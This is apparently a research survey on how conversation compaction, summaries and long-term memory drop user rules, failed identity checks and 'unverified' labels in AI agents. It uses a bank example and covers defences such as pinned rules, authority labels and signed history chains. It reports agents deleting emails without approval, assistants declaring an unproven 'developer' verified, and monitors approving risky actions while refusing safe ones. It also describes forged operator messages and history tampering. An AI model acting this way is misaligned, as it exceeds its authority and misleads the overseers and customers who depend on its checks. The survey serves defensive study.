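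The team also ran the inbox test in which an agent deleted emails without approval. This happened in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards, although the message telling the agent to continue never authorised a deletion. Only 25 of the summaries kept the user's instruction to wait. Of the 75 sessions that lost it, 28 (37 per cent) ended in deletions, which is very close to Chen's figure. Having the instruction in the context made deletions much less common but did not rule them out. They still occurred in 2 of the 25 sessions that kept it, and in 13 of 100 sessions when the researchers repeated it straight after compaction.

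The problem is probably less severe for a bank than the 17 per cent figure implies. For the ordinary chat setting, the researchers built each history by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, and by default they put the instruction at the very top. A summariser might treat such an instruction as part of a conversation that had ended, even though it was worded to apply for the rest of the session. Instructions nearer the end survived more often, and survival reached roughly 90 per cent in one set of shorter histories of about 10,000 tokens. But the artificial joins can't explain all the losses, because the team also tested 126 instructions that people had written in real software projects, using the coding sessions that followed, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them.

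Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, got a much milder result from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. From 44 sessions that had been compacted, they used a model to extract 269 instructions that users had given before compaction, and had a model check whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81 per cent of the instructions. A judge from a different model family put the losses at 24.5 per cent instead of 19.

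The summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The last two kinds were about six times as likely to disappear. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information required to continue the task, and that rules are lost because the work can continue without them, though not correctly. A coding agent can also reread its files to see what it was building, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the chat.

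It's hard to say exactly why 81 per cent is so far from 17. The real sessions weren't stitched together from separate conversations, and their agents were probably better at summarising than the mostly small open models that Wang and colleagues tested. The samples also contained different instructions. More than a third of those in the recorded sessions were about what to build, and summaries rarely drop that kind. Even the better figure is worrying for a bank, because if one summary in three loses the rule about the code check and many customers have long chats, a customer will eventually ask to change their address after the rule has been lost.

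Repeated compaction loses more instructions, because each summary starts from the previous one. Salle and colleagues watched agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to carry constraints forward, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

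The study could not show that losing the rules caused any cheating. Agents that cheated had started doing so before their first compaction, and an agent already breaking a rule may have less reason to write it down. For the recorded sessions, the researchers measured only what the summaries kept, not what the agents did next.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Rules in a preserved system message survived, so the simplest remedy is to put them there. Dana's bank can do this with the code rule because it wrote that rule. This is harder with rules that arrive during a chat, for instance if Dana asks the assistant never to change anything on account 417 without showing her the details first.

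Chen proposes pinning for such cases. The application copies each rule into a separate store, leaves it out of every compaction, and puts it back word for word afterwards. With pinning, there were no violations in any of the seven models, either after ordinary compaction or under the basic attempts to get a rule deleted. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than half a per cent of the 10,000 or more at which such software typically starts compacting. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99 per cent of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was in an uncompacted conversation. The agents also followed the rule when Chen pinned it among 15 irrelevant ones.

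Even pinned rules can be left out if they don't all fit in the space available. Santos-Grueiro simulated 48 situations, in many of which the rules were too long to fit. An application that included as many rules as it could went ahead with some missing in 25 of the 48, without any warning. More space reduced this only to 20. A check before each call to the model solved the problem. The application works out which rules apply and stops if they don't all fit. With this check, it stopped in all 25 of the situations where it had previously gone ahead with rules missing.

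After a stop, the bank would have to split the task, find more space, block the tools that change accounts, or pass Dana to a member of staff. But it would at least know that something was wrong. Santos-Grueiro found that combining exact copies with a fit check prevented silent omissions as well as the more elaborate design he had proposed.

The application also has to identify a rule before it can pin it. Chen's method assumes that each rule can be quoted, so it would miss a rule that someone only implies. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to copy the instructions out of every user message. The resulting list contained 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions, and compliance on multiple-choice questions rose from about 54 per cent to 93 to 96 per cent. The remaining instructions were still lost, and the list would omit any rule that arrived in a document, because the small model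 read only what users wrote.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add a check after each compaction. The application collects rules from trusted messages before any outside material enters the context, so that material can't influence the list. A model then compares the new summary with the list, and ordinary code blocks or repairs the summary if a rule is missing. They tested their wider auditing system on 120 runs with several kinds of planted faults. Checks in ordinary code found 110 of the faults and missed only rules lost through paraphrase. The full system, which includes checks by a model, found 118. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that nobody has measured the cost or accuracy of the rule comparison on real failures.

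A pinned rule is also still only text in the context. In Chen's tests, a recent message that falsely claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the pinned rules raised violations from 0 to 17 per cent. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced this to 10 per cent. The model cannot reliably distinguish a real policy change from a forged one when both arrive in the same context. The inbox test also showed that a model sometimes fails to follow a rule that is plainly in view. A check in ordinary code when the tool is called would not depend on how the model interprets the text.

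### Failed and withdrawn checks

All of these measurements concern the loss of rules. No published study appears to measure how often shortening a conversation removes the record of a failed or withdrawn check, or what models do next. The rates for rules may be a poor guide, because a summary is usually meant to describe the current state of the work. It might include two failed code checks as part of that state, or it might just as easily omit them as old problems that no longer matter. An experiment could test this by compacting two versions of Dana's session, one with a pass and one with two failures, and counting how often the assistant changes the address in each.

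The closest work is *ResidualAuth* (2026), which examines what an agent must remember about permissions to respond correctly when someone later revokes one. In one of its test cases, an administrator gives a manager permission to use a channel, and the manager passes that permission on to an agent. The agent then receives a second permission for the same channel, directly from the administrator in one version and from the manager again in the other. At this point, the summary "the agent may post" would be accurate in both versions. After many messages in which nothing changes, the administrator revokes the manager's permission. The agent may still post if its second permission came from the administrator, but not if both came through the manager.

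A summary that keeps only the current answer therefore discards what the agent needs to work out the later one. Dana's pass similarly depends on the phone number the bank had on file. If the bank discovers that a thief changed that number last week, the pass should no longer count, but a model that has only "Code check passed" to go on can't tell that the pass depended on the number.

Some ways of shortening a conversation preserve rules but would not preserve the record of a failed check. In Chen's comparison, the safest method was to keep the beginning and end of the conversation. It produced no violations because the rule was in the oldest message, but Dana's failed checks are in the middle and would be cut. Another common method keeps the messages but clears old tool results. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, the tool's name and inputs remain, and a short placeholder replaces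 the result. In Dana's session, the model would see that the code check had run twice, but not how either attempt ended, and would then see a customer's message saying that the code part is finished. That is arguably more misleading than seeing no record of the checks. Shah and Kathrotia favour placeholders over summaries because placeholders avoid rewriting the user's instructions. This is sensible for preserving rules, but it could remove the result that matters here.

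The application could also pin the outcome, but it would have to update that note after every attempt, using results that it holds itself. A note that the code check failed twice becomes wrong as soon as Dana passes, and a note recording the pass becomes wrong if the bank withdraws it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals outside the prompt for a related reason. When an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash, the software may cut or replay the conversation. A single approval can then authorise the same action more than once unless something outside the conversation counts its uses.

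## How does an unverified claim come to be treated as verified?

A claim can also gain authority as software passes it along. The customer at Dana's bank writes that the code part is finished. The assistant may judge that statement, a summary may repeat it, a memory store may keep it until next week, and another program may then rely on it. The claim can come to seem more certain at each stage, even if nobody lies and no new evidence arrives.

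### An assistant that marks its own test

The process starts with the assistant's own verdict on the claim. Abbas and Xu tested five assistants in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*: ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. The user claimed to be one of the model's developers but gave no password, employee record or other proof, and all five assistants rejected the claim. The researchers then asked each assistant to write ten questions that would tell a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the claim on the answers.

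Claude refused to set the test because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions but treated them as a test of knowledge and concluded that it could not verify who the user was. Qwen and Mistral asked about supposedly internal matters, such as training data and evaluation methods. They graded the answers and returned "Verified". Qwen then welcomed the user back to the team and offered to help with the codebase. Llama gave no formal verdict but accepted the user as its original developer.

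The researchers prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. Qwen judged that the answers went beyond public knowledge, although it had no list of non-public facts to compare them with.

This procedure is circular. A real check compares what a person supplies with something the checker holds independently, as when a bank compares a typed code with the one it sent. Here the model had only its own questions and standard for a good answer. If it lacked the true answer, it could test only whether the reply sounded right, and if it had the answer, other people could have had it too. Harder questions would not fix this, because a colleague, a leaked document or another language model could supply the answers, so a correct answer would not show who the person was.

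A customer who can't receive the bank's code might similarly ask the assistant to quiz her about her account. This check would be less circular, because the assistant may be able to look up the real answers. But the person typing as Dana has just discussed fees and statements over many messages, so the assistant may already have told her what she needs to pass. Even a fair quiz would only test what she knows, and the bank's rule requires checking that she has the phone.

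When the researchers asked whether the new status changed anything, Qwen and Mistral both said it brought no extra access or permissions and did not relax their safety rules. These reassuring answers are only the models' descriptions of their own behaviour, and the experiment gave them no tools to misuse. Llama faced a more practical test. After accepting the user, it claimed to see hidden details of its own deployment, some of which did not fit the Windows computer it was running on, but it still refused to give out server names, access keys or other secrets.

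The study is small, covering only five assistants. It omits the versions of ChatGPT and Claude and the number of times the researchers ran each conversation. Llama also went through a longer sequence of questions than the others. The results show that some recent assistants can verify a stranger in this way, but not how often this would happen at a bank.

The verdict becomes more dangerous once software stores it. Abbas and Xu describe a summary that records the user's role as developer and the status as verified, which a later component could treat as fact. They did not test this step, but other researchers have tested similar ones.

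### What happens when the word "unverified" disappears

Many systems use a monitor, a second model that approves or refuses actions another model proposes. The monitor often sees only a short note about the request, not the conversation behind it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu measured how much a monitor's decision depends on whether the note mentions that the authorisation is unverified.

Hu wrote 40 actions that would be acceptable with real authorisation and risky without it, such as issuing a $480 refund or giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each action appeared in four conditions:

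- **No claim:** the note contained only the request.
- **Marker visible:** the note added that another agent asserted the action was authorised, and marked this as unverified.
- **Marker lost:** the note added only that the action was authorised.
- **Verified:** the note added that the action was authorised, and marked this as verified.

The main measure is the status-loss effect, which is the approval rate without the unverified marker minus the rate with it:

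*Δ*<sub>status</sub> = *p*<sub>lost</sub> − *p*<sub>visible</sub>

Llama-3.1-8B approved 5 per cent of the risky actions with the marker visible and 60 per cent with it lost, so its status-loss effect was 60 − 5 = 55 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-14B the rates were 9 and 98 per cent, which gives 89 points. (For these open models, the approval rate is the average probability that the model gave to the answer "approve".)

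Explicitly labelling the claim "verified" made almost no further difference. With the label, Llama approved 61 per cent of the actions and Qwen 98 per cent, so both models treated a claim with no stated status much like one that someone had checked.

The no-claim condition helps to separate the effect of losing the warning from the effect of the claim. Llama approved 24 per cent of the actions when the note didn't mention authorisation, so about 19 of its 55 points came from losing the warning and 36 from the claim. Qwen approved 75 per cent in the same condition, so about 66 of its 89 points came from losing the warning and only 22 from the claim. Qwen's tendency to approve most actions unless a label urged caution mattered more than the claim did.

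The words naming the agent that had made the claim disappeared along with the marker. A separate test left out the word "unverified" but kept a note of the source, describing the claim only as "requester-reported". Llama then approved 19 per cent of the actions, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 87 per cent. The source note was enough to keep Llama from approving most of the actions but had little effect on Qwen2.5-14B.

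Some monitors ignored the marker even when they could see it. Mistral-7B approved every risky action with the marker visible. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4 per cent of them with no claim and 99 per cent when the note contained a claim plainly marked as unverified. Losing the marker therefore made little difference to these models.

Nine of the monitors were open models from about 2024 with at most 14 billion parameters, and a tenth was GPT-4o-mini, from the same year. The only newer one was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, whose approval rate rose from 6 to 98.5 per cent when the marker disappeared. The effect therefore occurs in at least one recent model, but one model sampled five times per action is weak evidence about other recent models.

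Hu also attached authorisation claims to requests from two publicly available safety benchmarks. Across nine open models, an unsupported claim raised the average approval rate from 16 to 30 per cent for harmful prompts and from 53 to 74 per cent for unsafe tool actions. Approval rose even though the note in these tests still attributed the claim to a supervisor.

### Where the status gets lost

Hu checked 60 summaries and 250 memory notes to see how often ordinary software drops the marker. He used two strong models to judge whether each still made clear that nobody had verified the authorisation.

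The summaries lost the status outright in 10 to 13 per cent of cases, or 17 per cent counting those that only weakened it. Most of the losses came from the smallest summariser, Qwen2.5-1.5B. These figures depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o-mini classed 75 per cent of the same summaries as failures, including many that both stronger judges considered faithful.

Memory compressors, which cut a note down to a short entry for later use, did much worse. Of the five models, Mistral-7B did best, losing the status outright in 36 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did worst, losing it in 90 per cent. Llama had kept the status 98 per cent of the time when writing summaries, so the task evidently mattered as well as the model. This may be because a very short entry has room for a conclusion but not for how anyone reached it. One component reduced an unverified request to an instruction to reset a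 chief executive's password and send out the new one, "as per authorization".

The same study then joined the stages together. One model proposed an action with an unverified claim, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised it, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary for memory, and a monitor decided. Hu also included 16 safe, routine requests that a monitor should approve. The results, in per cent, were:

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, marker intact | Risky actions approved, after the pipeline | Safe requests refused, marker intact | Safe requests refused, after the pipeline |
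|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 81 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 67 | 47 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 57 | 100 | 0 |

After the pipeline, the monitors approved 57 to 81 per cent of the risky actions. They had not performed very well before it either. With the marker intact, Qwen2.5-14B refused everything, including safe requests to move an optional talk and to send a customer a standard receipt. The marker made the monitors more cautious in general, but not much better at telling which actions needed authorisation.

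These rates probably overstate the risk in a well-built system, because the pipeline used the least reliable of the five summarisers.

### Why better wording did not settle it

Using a summariser that keeps the status more often did not solve the problem. When Hu replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B with Llama-3.1-8B and left the other components unchanged, the share of notes in which the status wording survived rose from 59 to 98 per cent. The monitors still approved 43 to 48 per cent of the risky actions, compared with at most 4 per cent when the marker was intact. The better summariser seems to have lowered approval by about ten percentage points, but the sample was too small to be sure of that.

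The wording survived, but often in a weaker position. A typical summary first stated that the action was authorised and within policy, then added "Verification not available." A person might read the second sentence as a note about a missing document and miss that it undermines the first.

Hu tested this explanation by putting the same warning back into notes that had lost it, either at the end or beside the claim. With Qwen2.5-7B as the monitor, approval was 99 per cent when the warning was at the end and 57 per cent when it was beside the claim. With Llama, the difference was only five percentage points. Only four notes per monitor were suitable for this test, so it is weak evidence that position matters. The pipeline also changed the length and tone of the notes, which may account for some of the remaining approvals.

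Explicit instructions had uneven effects. Hu told six monitors to count authorisation only if someone had verified it, and to refuse or escalate otherwise. This removed the status-loss effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also made Llama refuse many legitimate requests, even when the note marked their authorisation as verified. Telling the summariser to preserve the source and status worked fully for Llama and Mistral but only partly for the Qwen models.

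A developer might instead put the status in a labelled field, in a format such as JSON, hoping that a summariser will copy it. Llama-3.1-8B kept the status every time when it was in ordinary prose, but only 10 per cent of the time when it was in a JSON field. Qwen2.5-7B kept it 20 to 25 per cent of the time in prose and 85 to 88 per cent of the time in JSON. A format that works with one summariser may therefore fail after a change of model, much as Chen found for rules in compaction.

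All these remedies leave the status in text that a model can rewrite or misread. *Silence Is Endorsement* recommends that software keep the status separate from that text, attached to the specific claim, and that the monitor read it directly. Hu did not build or test such a system. In Dana's case, the monitor would get "two attempts, not passed" from the bank's table, whatever the summary contains.

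### Claims in long-term memory

An assistant with long-term memory can carry a claim into Dana's future conversations. Shah and Kathrotia write that "authority collapse" occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, and that storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions, but the original study supports a narrower claim.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines consolidation, in which software extracts facts, preferences and rules worth keeping from a conversation. Authority collapse occurs when the stored memory keeps a claim but drops the information about its source that limited how the claim could be used.

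The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations from 50 customer-service histories. In the first version of one pair, a tool result contained a third party's report that the user's home city was Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, the user stated this herself. Either version could produce the memory "The user's home city is Asterhaven". But even if the third party's report was correct, only the second version gave the assistant permission to use the city in a later action on the user's behalf.

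Seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote memories from these conversations under seven sets of instructions. The researchers adapted five of the sets from real memory products, such as Mem0 and Letta, but did not run the products themselves.

A combination of model and instructions counted towards the 48 if it stored even one of its 350 unauthorised claims without the necessary limits. On average, the combinations stored 17.8 per cent of the claims without those limits, stored 8.2 per cent with them, and did not store the remaining 74 per cent. GPT-5.5 with an older set of Mem0 instructions was the only combination without a failure, because it stored none of the unauthorised claims.

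The figure of 48 out of 49 therefore shows that the fault is widespread, but not how often it occurs when a claim is stored. The models stored the claim in 26.0 per cent of all cases and dropped its limits in 17.8 per cent, or about two-thirds of the cases where they stored it. When the researchers required the models to store the claim, the share of all cases in which it lost its limits rose to 55.8 per cent. Adding an instruction to record who said what, and whether the user had agreed, reduced that share to 9.9 per cent.

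In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave the same seven models a ready-made memory and a later request that depended on it. They counted how often the model took the prohibited action when the claim was unauthorised, and how often it took the same action when the user really had authorised it. Code checked that the tool call was exactly right. The average results, in per cent, were:

| What the model saw | Prohibited action taken | Permitted action taken |
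|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Claim with its source described in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| Claim without its source, plus a general warning about memory | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Claim without its source, plus a correct authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| Claim with its source in words, plus a correct authority label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

In the first row, the models acted about equally often in the authorised and unauthorised cases because they received identical text in both, as with the two histories of Dana's session. The general warning made them act less often but no more selectively. Describing the source in words helped only a little, which fits Hu's finding that words kept in the history may not change a decision.

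The authority label worked much better. It placed each memory in one of three categories, and the instructions explained what the model could do with each. With the label, six of the seven models took the prohibited action less than 2 per cent of the time, even without a description of the source. GPT-5.4 mini still took it in 33 per cent of cases. The label was always correct in this experiment, so in those cases the model had the right information but did not use it properly.

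The elimination that Shah and Kathrotia mention comes from a third experiment with one selected pipeline. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. Qwen3.7-Max searched the original conversation for the message that had established each memory, and ordinary code turned that message's role into a label. The labels reduced prohibited actions from 59 of 350 cases (16.9 per cent) to none. The pipeline completed 140 permitted actions with labels and 139 without, so the labels did not make it overcautious.

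This result is encouraging for current models, but "eliminated" is true only of that pipeline. The 350 cases came from 50 base conversations. If each conversation is counted once, zero failures in 50 is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 6 per cent. Another paper's one-sentence summary left out the original study's qualifications, which is a mild example of the fault that the sentence describes.

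### A source label is not a verification status

The labels in this study would rank the evidence about Dana's code check in the wrong order. The researchers' policy labels a direct statement from the user "Authorized", a statement from the assistant "Attested", and anything from a tool "Unendorsed". This makes sense for a home city or a seating preference, where the user is the right person to decide. If the bank adopted the policy unchanged, the customer's message that the code part is finished would get the highest label, and the application's own record of two failures would get the lowest because it arrives as a tool result.

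Zhan and colleagues allow for some of this. They leave the choice of labels to each deployment, suggest that trusted tools could have their own label, and note that "Authorized" does not override a separate confirmation requirement. The bank would need a policy that depends on the kind of claim. Dana's word is enough to record where she wants her money sent, because that is her decision, but her claim to have passed an identity check should never count as more than a report, because she doesn't decide whether she passed.

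The labels also depend on accurate message roles. The researchers assumed that an attacker could not change who appeared to have written each message. If someone can insert a forged turn before consolidation, the software may give the false claim a label that looks correct and store them together.

### Does a claim become more reliable by passing through a tool?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, offer a general explanation for these failures, arguing that agent software confuses how information arrived with the reason to believe it. Suppose an agent asks a "risk expert" tool about a task, and the tool is just another language model. The second model's opinion comes back labelled as a tool result, so the agent treats it as a finding about the world.

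They define a claim's warrant, meaning its support, as a pair:

warrant(*P*) = ⟨*O*, *I*⟩

A claim is supported by observations and by the rules that lead from them to the claim. A step adds support only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule that someone has validated. Semantic laundering happens when a weakly supported claim passes through a tool, an interface or another model and the system then treats it as strongly supported, although the step added no such observation or rule.

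The paper compares this to the Gettier problem in philosophy, which concerns justified beliefs that are true only by luck. For example, a summary might wrongly record that Dana passed her code check just before she passes it on another device. The record would then be true, but not because of anything the summary was based on.

Romanchuk and Bondar's main result is a "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing", which rests on three assumptions about the software: it treats the agent's statements and tool results as the same kind of thing, it accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool does, and it lets statements written by a model influence how much authority it gives a claim. If one of the tools contains a language model, that tool's output counts as an observation and can raise the status of another model's claim. They conclude that circular justification is inevitable in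 such a system and that better models cannot remove it.

The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. It shows only that a model's statement can influence a claim's status, not that the claim rests on nothing else. An application could give a model's opinion some weight and still refuse to change an address until the codes match. If the bank's only tools were database queries, there would be no second model to make the reasoning circular. The paper acknowledges that its second assumption causes trouble only when some tools generate statements of their own.

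The paper reports no experiment and takes the view that its theorem does not need one. The measured results still bear on its claim about better models. Claude and ChatGPT avoided a false verdict on the developer claim when three other assistants did not, and an instruction to record sources cut authority collapse from 55.8 to 9.9 per cent. Models and instructions can therefore make a large difference while the relevant information is still available. The argument is right about memories that have lost their source, because even the 2026 models could not then tell authorised claims from unauthorised ones.

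The same reasoning applies when a second model checks the first. If the second model reads only the first model's note, it has no new evidence about whether Dana passed. It may catch a careless mistake, but its approval should not make her claim count as verified. It would get new evidence by querying the table of code checks, even if it were the same model as the first.

Romanchuk and Bondar propose sorting tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the outside world. Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform existing observations in a fixed way. Generators, such as language models, produce new statements, which the software should never accept as observations. Under this scheme, the comparison of Dana's two codes would count as evidence, but an assistant's opinion about whether she seems genuine would not. Authority labels also track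 where a claim came from, so their success gives the idea some indirect support.

But the classes are too coarse for the bank. Both the tool that opens an uploaded letter and the simulated shop's lookup that accepted a made-up name and postcode would count as observers.

Long-term memory is the hardest case for the scheme. Suppose a model stores "Dana has passed the code check" in a database, and the assistant looks it up a week later. The software would class the result as an observation because it came from a database query, even though the statement began as a model's guess. Whether a query result counts as evidence depends on who could write to the table.

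## How far does protecting the conversation history help?

Who can write to the chat history matters just as much. If the person typing as Dana can't change earlier messages, they can't replace two failed code checks with a pass. Russinovich and Salem, who showed that models continue from invented assistant turns, propose two remedies. The bank can keep the history on its own server and ignore any copy the browser sends, or it can leave the history in the browser and sign it so that the server can detect changes.

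Both remedies assume that the user reaches the model through someone else's server. A person who runs an open model on her own computer controls all of its input, and Russinovich and Salem think protecting such a model would mean building signature checks into the model itself. A bank that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have this problem, because its users reach the model through those servers.

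### History held on the server

When the server stores the chat history, the browser sends only the new message and a session identifier. The server looks up the stored conversation, adds the message under the user label and builds the context, so the customer cannot supply an assistant or tool message. The server must also check that the session belongs to the logged-in customer, because otherwise a customer could add messages to a stranger's chat. Eurostar's server did not do this check properly.

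The disk space for storing every user's chats should be cheap for a bank, although Russinovich and Salem warn that such storage could be expensive. In *VCT*, a design for verifiable chat records, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test account with 20 conversations of realistic length, which contained 2.3 megabytes of text. A million such accounts would need 2.3 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. The bigger burden is probably that the bank has to secure a million people's private conversations and eventually delete them.

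The bank could leave storage to the model's provider instead. OpenAI keeps each response for 30 days by default, but sets no such limit on responses in a stored conversation. Google's *Interactions API*, which Google recommends for new projects with its Gemini models, keeps history for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier.

Anthropic's five-minute limit is much shorter. If Dana spends six minutes looking for her phone, the stored thread will have expired, and the bank will have to send the conversation again from another copy. If the only other copy is in her browser, the bank has the original problem again.

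Google's version stores inputs and outputs, but not the system instructions or the list of tools, which the developer has to send with every request. If an application left the instructions out of a request, the model would get an intact history without the bank's rule about codes.

API Evangelist (2026), a commentary site on programming interfaces, argues that there is also a commercial drawback. The more a product relies on history that Google holds, the more its developers depend on Google's service and not just on a model they could replace.

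All three companies still let developers send the whole history themselves. Their storage protects Dana's account only if the bank uses it and stops accepting histories from the browser.

### A signed chain of four messages

Signing allows the history to stay in the browser. One way to sign it is with a message authentication code, a short tag that software calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check the tag by recalculating it. A person can read the message and its tag without the key, but can't produce a valid tag for different text.

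If the server tagged each message separately, the customer could still delete, reorder or reuse genuine messages. The server can prevent most of this by chaining the tags, so that each tag also covers the one before it.

Suppose that Dana's chat has four messages. In message 1 the customer asks for a new payout address on account 417, and in message 2 the assistant asks for the code. Message 3 is the application's result, which reports two attempts and no pass. In message 4 the customer writes that the code part is finished. The server gives message number *i* the tag

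*t*<sub>*i*</sub> = MAC<sub>*K*</sub>(*s*, *i*, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, *m*<sub>*i*</sub>, *t*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

where *K* is the bank's secret key, *s* identifies the session, *i* is the message's position, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is its role, *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is its text and *t*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the previous tag. Message 1 has no predecessor, so the server uses a fixed starting value.

The browser stores the messages with their tags and returns them with the next request. The server then recalculates every tag from the beginning and rejects the request if any differ. Only the newest message may lack a tag, and the server always labels it as the user's, regardless of the label the browser sent.

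| Change made in the browser | Result when the server recalculates the tags |
|---|---|
| Message 3 now reports a pass | Tag 3 doesn't match the new text |
| Message 4 now has the tool label | Tag 4 doesn't match the new role |
| An extra assistant message thanks Dana for confirming her identity | The extra message has no valid tag |
| Last week's genuine pass for account 522 replaces message 3 | The copied tag belongs to a different session |
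| Message 3 is missing | Tag 4 doesn't match its new position or the tag now before it |
| Messages 3 and 4 are both missing | Every remaining tag matches |

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a similar chain on a log of ten entries. The tampering took five forms, including editing, deleting and reordering entries, but not cutting entries off the end. The check detected the tampering in all 500 trials, as the mathematics predicts, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

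The last row of the table shows why that omission matters. The customer can return only messages 1 and 2, then write again that she has finished. Every message in this history is genuine, but the failed attempts are missing. To detect the deletion, the server has to remember that the session had already reached position 4. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a counter that does this. It rises with every update, and the software rejects any request that carries an old number.

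This makes signing somewhat less appealing. Russinovich and Salem call signatures the more scalable remedy because the server doesn't have to store the chats, but it now has to store a number marking the latest position in every open session. That number takes far less space than a conversation, but a server that can store it could just as easily store whether the code check passed.

A strict chain also rejects innocent edits, such as a customer going back to reword a question. To allow such edits, Xing and colleagues make each edited version a new branch, with its own chain that starts from the shared messages. The user and the server both sign a single value that covers every branch of every conversation in the account.

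The extra data in their test account came to about 1 kilobyte per conversation. That was 0.9 per cent of the size of the text when messages were a realistic length, but three times its size when they were only a few words long. A bank's chats are often short, so the proportion there could be well above 0.9 per cent, though a kilobyte is still trivial. With realistic text, adding a message took about 9 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 58. These times come from a local prototype and leave out the network, but a customer waiting for a model to reply is unlikely to notice them.

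### What the providers sign

Anthropic already runs something close to a chained check, though for a different purpose. Its models return their reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the caller sends back with later requests. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, in 2025 the signature on each block verified only that Claude had produced it. *Preserved thinking*, a newer Anthropic developer guide, describes a signature that also depends on the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. Each block also records the one before it. If the caller edits an earlier message and then returns a later block, the service rejects the request by default.

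In November, Anthropic began to enforce this for every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). For four other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since the end of August. According to an Anthropic help page also titled *Preserved thinking*, the purpose is to prevent distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that precedes a block.

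The check would do little for Dana's bank if the bank forwards whatever history the browser sends. A customer who changes the failed result but leaves the later thinking blocks in place will trigger the error. If she also deletes those blocks, the request goes through, because Anthropic lets developers remove them. The check prevents Claude's reasoning from being used in an altered conversation, but it doesn't require a conversation to contain any reasoning.

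Protecting the history also creates extra work for developers. An application that puts the current time in its system prompt, or that shortens old messages itself, must now make those changes in ways that Anthropic supports or drop the affected blocks. Anthropic warns that dropping them can greatly increase the number of tokens the model produces.

Google's *Thought signatures* describes a narrower check for Gemini 3 models. The service requires a signature on the model's tool calls in the current turn, but doesn't check earlier turns or ordinary text. The signature is attached to the model's request for a tool, not to the result that the application sends back, which is the message that matters in Dana's chat. Google also documents how developers can skip the check when they import a history from another model. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning for the caller to send back, but its guide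 to conversation state describes no check on the surrounding messages.

None of these features would stop a customer from rewriting a history stored in her browser. To prevent this, a bank has to keep the history on a server or build the chain itself.

### What the model sees after the check

Even a perfect chain protects only the history *H*, while the model receives the context *E*(*H*). The server could verify all of Dana's messages and then drop the oldest ones to save space, and the model would no longer see the failed checks.

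Compaction produces a summary that none of the old tags cover, so the server has to sign it separately. If the summariser wrongly writes that the customer finished the code check, the signature will confirm only that the bank's own software produced that sentence. The false sentence may then look more trustworthy than the customer's original message. Anthropic's check also starts again at the latest summary when Anthropic's own service does the compacting.

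The chain also can't protect against a single message whose text imitates several turns. The customer did send that message, so the server gives it the user label and a valid tag. *A2AS* (2025) describes a scheme that attaches a separate integrity code to each prompt, so that an application can reject altered prompts and trace where they came from. The imitation would pass this check too, because nobody altered the message.

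Information about the true author helps only if the model uses it, and Ye and colleagues found that models often rely on style instead. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes changing the model's design to address this. The application would label each piece of text with its source, and the model would receive the label as a separate signal, not as more words in the prompt. If this worked perfectly, the model would identify the supposed pass as an ordinary claim written by the customer.

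Signing also has to cover every route into the context. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes software that checks a signature on each stored memory and discards any memory that fails. This keeps forged memories from reaching the model, but the same false text can still arrive as a fake tool result unless the software checks tool results too.

### Integrity and truth

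A valid tag gives a message integrity, meaning the bank can tell which source the message came from and that nobody has changed it since. The tag doesn't show that the message is true. The customer's statement that the code part is finished is authentic, complete and in its proper place in the chain, but it is still only a claim. An uploaded letter saying that a branch has confirmed her identity could have an equally valid tag.

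Designers of signing systems usually state the limits of what their systems guarantee. Xing and colleagues state that their records give no evidence that a model's answers are correct. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the traffic of model services, guarantees only that a trusted party linked a particular request to a particular output.

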